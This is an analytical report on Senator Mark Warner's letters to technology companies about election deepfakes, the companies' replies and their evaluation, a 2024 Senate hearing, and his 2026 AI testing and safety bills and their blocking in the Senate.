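Warner found a "very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing on enforcement". This is accurate, since Google, Meta, OpenAI and X all described their rules at length but none reported how many election deepfakes it had removed or how many people it had assigned to find them. However, none of Warner's nine questions mentioned staff, budgets or removals. The only figure he requested, the engagement rate of public education, did not appear in any of the four letters. He seems to have noticed the gap in his questions. In September he and Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota wrote to technology chief executives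 again, and this time they asked about staffing, according to Broadband Breakfast.

Warner also saw little sign of "detailed and sustained" work with local media, civic groups and election officials. This was a little hard on the companies, since X had held webinars for state election directors, joined exercises with local officials in several states and promised state officials a direct route for complaints. Meta worked with state and local officials to send voters alerts about registration and voting. His criticism is fairer about local media, since none of the four companies named a programme for local newsrooms in the United States.

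His third complaint was that few companies gave victims of impersonation clear ways to report it and get a remedy. He mentioned older people who lose money to fraud and teenagers threatened with fake sexual images. YouTube's removal process was a clear exception. X also had a form, but it was mainly for reporting accounts that pose as someone else, which does not help a victim when the person posting the fake uses their own name. The AI vendors did worse, apart from ElevenLabs. A victim of extortion may have only hours, but none of the four large companies gave a deadline for acting on complaints.

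Warner was most worried about the lack of "robust and standardized information-sharing", and the replies support his concern. Neither Google nor Meta answered his question about a common database, and Fernández offered only to "explore ways to collaborate". C2PA, which Google cited, helps platforms recognise content that carries a credential, but it does not let one platform warn another about a harmful fake without one. Meta gave the only real example of cooperation. It had worked with an unnamed AI company to disrupt deceptive networks that used both companies' services, which was well short of a system all the companies could use.

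### The Brennan Center's evaluation

The Brennan Center checked the signatories against the accord itself in February 2025. It used three sources for each company: the reply to Warner, any progress update on the accord's website, and the answer to an email asking for specific actions and anything new since the earlier documents (Brennan Center, 2025). It rated each of the eight commitments as met, partially met, not met or not applicable. A company's overall rating on a commitment is the best of its three separate ratings. The results for eleven signatories follow.

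| Company | Met | Partially met | Not met | Not applicable | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | All three sources |
| ElevenLabs | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | All three sources |
| Amazon | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Reply to Warner, email |
| Adobe | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Reply to Warner, update |
| Anthropic | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Reply to Warner, update |
| IBM | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Reply to Warner |
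| Inflection AI | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | Email |
| Arm | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | Reply to Warner, email |
| GitHub | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 | All three sources, with Microsoft's reply to Warner |
| Intuit | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | Reply to Warner |
| Gen | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Email |

The center scored a missing submission as "not met", but it counted only the best rating across a company's documents, so a missing submission lowered the score only if the other documents did not cover the subject. Inflection AI, which had ignored Warner, still earned partial credit on six commitments from its email. IBM and Intuit had only their replies to Warner, so anything they left out of those counted against them. A company may therefore have scored low because it did little or because it did not describe what it did.

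The center agreed with Warner that the companies had policies. Five of the eleven met the commitment to deal appropriately with deceptive content, and only IBM failed it outright. The companies did worst on public awareness, a commitment that Adobe and Google met, IBM met partially, and the other eight failed.

The center judged the companies' cooperation and outside engagement more generously than Warner did, mostly because the accord's commitments were less demanding than his requests. It found that four of the eleven met the commitment on sharing between companies, and five met the one on civil society. A company could meet the first by sharing good practice, without joining a database. IBM met the second partly by co-founding a technology ethics lab at the University of Notre Dame, which is not the local work Warner had in mind.

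Google's perfect score deserves some scepticism. The center marked Amazon down on sharing for listing memberships without explaining what it did in them, but Google's answer to Warner on the same subject was also largely a list of memberships. More importantly, the center's three sources were all the companies' own accounts, and it did not test whether the measures worked. Meta had told Warner that it labelled AI images when it detected standard markers, yet Instagram missed most of the AI images in Indicator's later test.

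### The September 2024 hearing

On September 18, Warner's committee questioned Kent Walker of Google, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Nick Clegg of Meta. X sent nobody. Warner said at the hearing that some companies had given specific answers to his letters while others "simply ignored even responding" (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Open Hearing* transcript, 2025).

At the hearing, the company witnesses gave some details that were not in the letters. When Clegg repeated Meta's figure of 40,000 staff, Senator Michael Bennet of Colorado said he was "deeply skeptical of the numbers" and asked about spending instead. Clegg then gave the $20 billion figure and added that Meta had spent around $5 billion over the past year. Smith said Microsoft had trained more than 4,700 people in 23 countries and that the Republican National Convention had put content credentials on over 4,000 images.

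But deepfakes were a secondary subject. Walker said that AI had not yet brought a "sea change" in attacks, and Warner spent much of his time on Russian copies of the Fox News and Washington Post websites. He asked how many Americans had seen the copies, but the companies did not have the number with them.

Republicans on the committee objected that official pressure on platforms threatens free speech. Marco Rubio of Florida, then the vice chairman, accepted that platforms should remove counterfeit news sites, but he was concerned about how they treat opinions that Americans already hold and a foreign government then amplifies. He argued that a platform that treats such an opinion as a foreign operation brands the American who holds it as a collaborator. He gave two examples of officials or experts being too sure of themselves. In 2020 platforms restricted a New York Post story about Hunter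 Biden's laptop, and former intelligence officials separately suggested that it looked like Russian disinformation, which it was not. Officials had also pressed companies to suppress claims that Covid-19 came from a laboratory, which US intelligence agencies later took seriously. Clegg conceded that Facebook had temporarily demoted the laptop story, said he regretted it and said the company no longer did this.

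Tom Cotton of Arkansas thought the threat was exaggerated. He cited the committee's finding that in 2016 Twitter users produced more election content in about three hours than all the Russian agents combined. He also asked who would decide which AI images were harmless jokes and which were disinformation.

Warner answered that Americans have a First Amendment right to say what they like, "no matter how crazy", and that he was concerned about foreign intelligence services that pick out and amplify divisive material. When Cotton attacked California's new deepfake laws, Warner asked the companies to also analyse the political deepfake laws in Alabama, Texas and Florida, three states governed by Republicans.

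The distinction between foreign and domestic speech works well for the counterfeit websites, but it does not settle Rubio's harder case, in which an American is speaking and foreign actors only amplify the message. The distinction is also hard to apply. Smith said companies could often, but not always, tell whether content came from abroad, and Walker admitted that Google probably could not know how much it was missing.

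The distinction also doesn't fit Warner's letters. He had asked companies to label and report deceptive AI content wherever it came from, and the accord makes no exception for domestic fakes. Requests limited to foreign operations would not have covered the New Hampshire robocall, which an American consultant commissioned to influence the state's primary.

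## The 2026 letters and Warner's turn to legislation

On March 16, 2026, seven and a half months before the midterm elections, Warner wrote to seventeen companies about deepfakes. Republicans controlled the Senate by then, so he was vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee and could no longer call the companies to a hearing himself. He recommended sixteen measures and wrote that he would welcome each company's public commitment to them. Unlike in his May 2024 letters, he asked no questions and set no deadline.

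### The letters of March 16, 2026

The full text is in Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026). Six of the measures are for companies that make AI models or media editing software, and ten are for social platforms and other distributors. Every company received both lists, including ElevenLabs, which does not run a social network, and Bluesky, which does not sell an image generator.

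When Warner makes recommendations instead of asking questions, a company knows exactly what he wants, and if it commits in public, outsiders can hold it to that. But recommendations are also easier to ignore. In 2024 Warner could name the four companies that had missed his deadline, but he couldn't do the same in 2026 because there was no deadline.

Most of the measures turn a question from May 2024 into a request, and several go further.

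| Subject | Question in May 2024 | Recommendation in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Marks of origin | Do companies attach content credentials? | Attach them, along with "prominent visible watermarks" |
| Other companies' products | Do licences for AI models require credentials? | Put the requirement in licences, for editing tools as well |
| Detection | Have companies worked on widely available tools? | Vendors share their methods with platforms, other vendors and trustworthy newsrooms; platforms consider publishing theirs |
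| Journalists and civil society | What help have companies given? | Vendors also set up "rapid-response" channels for checking suspect media |
| Impersonation | How can victims report it? | Provide reporting routes, look for impersonation without waiting for a report, and contact victims promptly |
| Database of violating content | Will platforms join a common one? | Each platform keeps one that the public can search |

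Unlike content credentials, a visible watermark survives a screenshot, and voters can see it without software. But a forger can crop it out or paint over it, and audio can't carry one, so it would not have helped with the New Hampshire robocall, one of the two examples of election manipulation in the letter.

The rapid-response channels are probably the best of the new ideas. They let a vendor run its detector for verified newsrooms and civil society groups while keeping it out of forgers' hands. Their main limit is that a vendor's detector usually works best on the vendor's own output. A reporter with a suspicious clip might have to ask a dozen companies, and even if none of them recognised it, the clip could have come from an open model that anyone can run at home. Warner also weakened the idea by asking platforms to consider open-sourcing their detection tools, which would let forgers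 test their fakes against them.

In 2024 Warner had asked only how victims could report impersonation. The new request shifts some of the work of finding fakes to the companies, which matters because people often learn of a fake after it has spread. But to find a fake of someone, a company needs a sample of that person's real face or voice. A sample is easy to get for a Senate candidate but much harder for a teenager, whose parents may not want a platform to hold one.

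Warner wanted the public database so that journalists and civil society groups could track manipulation campaigns. It would serve researchers better than the private exchange between platforms he had proposed two years earlier. It would also keep the fakes in circulation, so he asked for privacy and safety features to avoid harming victims a second time. For sexual images, the only safe version would probably hold digital fingerprints and descriptions without the images.

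Warner asked platforms to screen uploads for content credentials, but he did not ask them to keep the credentials or show them to users, although all eight platforms in a Washington Post test five months earlier had removed them. He also wanted companies to "appropriately resource" the rapid-response channels, but again did not ask for staff numbers, budgets or counts of removed fakes, even though he had criticised the 2024 replies for lacking this information.

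### Who received the letters

Nine of the seventeen companies had received his 2024 letters: Adobe, Anthropic, ElevenLabs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Snap and TikTok. The other eight were Bluesky, Canva, Cohere, Midjourney, Pinterest, Reddit, Synthesia and xAI. xAI had bought X, which received a 2024 letter, in 2025. Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters, and Canva sells design software to the general public. Warner included companies outside the Munich accord, so he was no longer using its membership to decide which companies to write to.

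Warner dropped the companies that had never said much about deepfakes, such as Arm, Intuit and NetApp. He also didn't write in 2026 to any of the four companies that ignored him in 2024. His omission of Amazon and Stability AI is harder to explain, because both make image generators. Stability AI is known for open models, whose users can leave out watermarks and credentials.

### Why Warner wrote again

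Warner (2026) gave two main reasons in the letters: generative AI had become far more capable since 2024, and the federal government had abruptly cut back its work on election security. He called the industry's voluntary efforts imperfect and no substitute for a federal law, but wrote that they and a patchwork of state laws were some of the only meaningful protection in place before the midterms. Biometric Update's *Senator presses tech platforms to crack down on deepfakes before midterms* described Warner as frustrated by the gap between companies' pledges and their enforcement.

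The evidence for the cutbacks is good. On May 6, Warner wrote to Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin that state and local officials were no longer getting the election training, resources and information that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had offered since 2018, according to MeriTalk's *Warner warns of CISA election security cuts ahead of midterms* (2026). The administration's 2027 budget proposal would end all funding for the agency's election security programme, including its advisers and information sharing. Route Fifty's *Senator warns CISA election security pullback could leave midterms vulnerable* (2026) reported that officials in Michigan and Georgia feared that election offices would be far less prepared in November. It also reported that the head of US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA) had testified that he expected foreign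 adversaries to target the elections.

Warner cited no evidence that AI capabilities had grown, though few people would dispute it. He mentioned the 2024 robocall and Russian-attributed media that denigrated a vice-presidential candidate that year, but conceded that these efforts had largely failed to affect the elections in any meaningful way. His case therefore rests on a forecast. Better tools and weaker federal defences make a damaging fake more likely, but not certain, and a sceptic such as Tom Cotton could cite Warner's concession as a reason to worry less.

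Warner's press release also has a domestic example that the letter lacks. The week before, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which campaigns for Republican Senate candidates, had released AI-generated videos of a sitting senator and of a Senate candidate. The example shows that deepfakes had become an ordinary campaign tool, but the recommendations only partly address it. A party committee that publishes a video under its own name is not hiding, so detectors and tracing add little, though a label would help. Warner left platforms to decide, through their advertising rules, whether to carry a labelled fake of an opponent at all.

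### The joint letter of October 2026

Other Democrats were writing to the platforms by the summer. In August, according to Congressman Kevin Mullin's *Lawmakers Raise Concerns Around Social Media Deepfakes, Meta's Rollback of Election Safeguards* (2026), 18 lawmakers wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They feared that the company had left voters more exposed to misinformation by withdrawing some of its election safeguards.

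Two weeks before the vote, Warner joined three other Democrats in a letter to technology chief executives. The others were Senator Alex Padilla of California and Representative Joe Morelle of New York, the senior Democrats on the committees that oversee elections, and Representative Jim Himes of Connecticut, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee. *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that they accused the companies of "backsliding" on election security. They asked social media companies and AI developers for stronger safeguards against false voting information, foreign influence campaigns and deceptive AI content. In Padilla's release, carried by Targeted News Service, they urged the companies to "enhance--not reduce" their efforts in the final days.

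The October request was broader than the one in March, since false voting information need not involve a fake image or voice, and a foreign influence campaign can use real footage and human writers. The request also came very late. A company can move staff or adjust its moderation in two weeks, but it can't build a credential system or negotiate new licence terms.

On October 21, Warner told Virginia reporters that he had sent 25 of the largest technology companies a "fairly testy letter," apparently this one. Belmore (2026), in *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises*, reported that he accused them of breaking a promise to take down or clearly label AI-made election fakes, saying, "They have hugely failed at this."

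That verdict is fair on labelling, since Indicator and The Post had both found platforms failing to label AI fakes. But the companies had promised less than Warner implied, because the Munich accord covered only 2024 and never required them to remove anything. Midjourney, Reddit and other recipients of the March letter had never signed the accord.

Warner also had a political reason to be blunt. He was thirteen days from an election against Bert Mizusawa, a retired Army general, and had made AI a defining issue of the race, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). But he had made much of the same criticism in 2024, when he was not on the ballot.

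### What the companies did before the midterms

Searches found no published reply to either letter and no company that publicly committed to the March recommendations. Some companies may have replied privately.

Newton (2026), in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms*, reported on election day that the leading AI developers had set up "war rooms", teams that watch for abuse and respond to it during an election. He called this an old playbook, and Facebook had opened a war room for the 2018 midterms. Such a team can act within hours on a fake that someone has noticed. If journalists can send it files, it is close to the rapid-response channel Warner had recommended, but it does nothing about fakes made with another company's model.

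The developers also faced the problem of chatbots giving voters wrong information, which Warner's March letter did not cover. Dille (2026), in *Tech companies brace for AI-driven election misinformation*, reported that the developers were under pressure because more Americans were turning to AI for information. A chatbot that gives the wrong polling date in plain text can keep someone from voting, and no watermark or content credential would catch the mistake. The Munich accord had also left out AI-generated text.

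The party committee's videos show that professional campaigners used deepfakes openly. Ahmed reported days before the vote that chatbots were still producing election deepfakes on request, so safeguards against creating them remained weak. That finding is weak evidence of how many fakes reached voters or changed anyone's mind, and the platforms hold most of the data needed to find out.

### Warner's bills on model security

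The March letters did not address how companies secure their models, which had been the main subject of the April 2023 letters. By 2026 Warner was pursuing that subject through legislation. In a Senate floor speech on July 21, he presented a "Framework for America's AI Future", a set of bills on topics including infrastructure, competition, safety and work. His office published the speech as *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026).

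One of the bills, the Secure A.I. Development Act, would have required developers to register their most advanced models. They would also have had to give the NSA each model's weights and details of how it runs at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). A company that did not comply would have paid at least $100,000 for every day the model stayed available. In April 2023 Warner had asked companies whether they took part in outside testing, which this bill would have made mandatory.

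The bill (Warner, 2026) has an unusual definition of a frontier model, which covers any model that performs well, or "could be modified" to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health and safety. This includes small but dangerous models, which the July 2023 commitments would have missed. But someone has to test a model to learn whether the law applies to it. The bill gave the job of designing those tests to a new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department.

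Under the bill, if the NSA found a dangerous flaw in a model, its director could share guidance to "inform voluntary vendor actions" but could not stop the release. The law firm King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* called this a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime. The bill would also have increased the risk of spies stealing a model's weights, because it would have put one more copy of them in a place that foreign intelligence services already try to enter.

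The same day, Senator Mark Warner (2026) announced the SAFE AI Act, which addresses the sexual images he had raised with companies in August 2023. It would have NIST lead model testing and bar federal agencies from buying AI systems that can generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images made without consent. It would also ban software designed to bypass AI safety controls and let people sue if their likeness appears in AI-made child sexual abuse material. Companies that had found his "lightweight" promises easy to ignore could lose federal sales and face lawsuits under the bill.

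### The bill Ted Cruz blocked

Warner spoke about AI safety often in September, as AI researchers resigned over safety concerns and prominent figures in the industry called for stronger oversight. In a September 15 interview reported in PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026), he argued that the United States could do more on safety without losing its race with China.

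Two weeks later he tried to pass a second testing bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. It was stricter than the July bill in several ways.

| | July bill | September bill |
|---|---|---|
| New body | Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, within NIST | AI Safety Board, within the Commerce Department |
| Who gets early access | The NSA | The board |
| Minimum time before release | 21 days | 45 days |
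| Duties after a problem | Voluntary incident reports | Mandatory reports within 30 days, or 72 hours if the threat to national security is imminent |
| Standards | Guidance for voluntary action | Enforceable technical standards and security controls, with a safety plan from each developer |

On September 29 Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. He described the bill as "pared down as possible" and said he had not spoken to any member of either party who thought action was unnecessary, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He argued that if Congress got safety wrong, it might miss its chance to deal with jobs, liability and national security. Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor, doubted that companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety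 ahead of their share price. Andy Kim of New Jersey pointed to safety incidents that AI companies had disclosed in the preceding weeks.

Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He wanted any federal standard to deal with the growing number of differing state AI laws, and he described AI as an economic and ideological race with China. He also said Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner".

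The complaint about haste has some force. The bill did not yet have a number, and unanimous consent would have passed it without a recorded vote or a chance to amend it. Warner's remark about his colleagues shows that they agreed Congress should do something, but not that they supported a 45-day rule. The complaint about authority is harder to assess, because Cruz did not say what the judges would decide. If they reviewed the board's orders, a company could challenge a bad one, but the court case could easily outlast the 45 days.

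Cruz said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risks with Majority Leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Some senators were already considering stronger powers than those in Warner's July bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) had reported on September 14 that negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. On the day Cruz objected, Republican Josh Hawley of Missouri called for mandatory testing before release. The dispute over state laws may therefore be a bigger obstacle than testing.

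The same day, technology executives and President Trump signed voluntary commitments at the White House. According to the text, it might make sense "over time" to turn them into law. On October 1, Warner said he would keep pushing his bill, but he expected Congress to stay away until after the election (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

### What changes in January 2027

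According to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026), Democrats will take control of both chambers and gain subpoena power when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027. If Warner, who was re-elected, becomes chairman again, he will be able to use subpoenas as well as letters.

With a subpoena, the committee could demand what the companies left out of their 2024 replies, such as how many election deepfakes they removed and how many people worked on finding them. It could also ask for the security records relevant to Warner's April 2023 questions. Companies can reasonably object to publishing these records because the details would help attackers, but that objection is weaker when the records would go to a committee that handles classified material every week.

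This has limits. The committee deals mainly with intelligence and foreign threats, so a deepfake made by an American campaign fits better with the committees that oversee elections. Investigators will also have to divide their attention between AI companies and other subjects. The latest entries in Hendrix and Jackson's tracker are mostly about the chipmaker Nvidia and export controls. Warner was chairman when four companies ignored his 2024 letter and X sent nobody to his hearing, and there is no public sign that he sought a subpoena for any of the five.

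Warner cannot pass his testing bill with subpoenas either. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, Cruz can still object to unanimous consent, and Trump would have to sign the bill. When reporters asked Trump on September 29 why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people."
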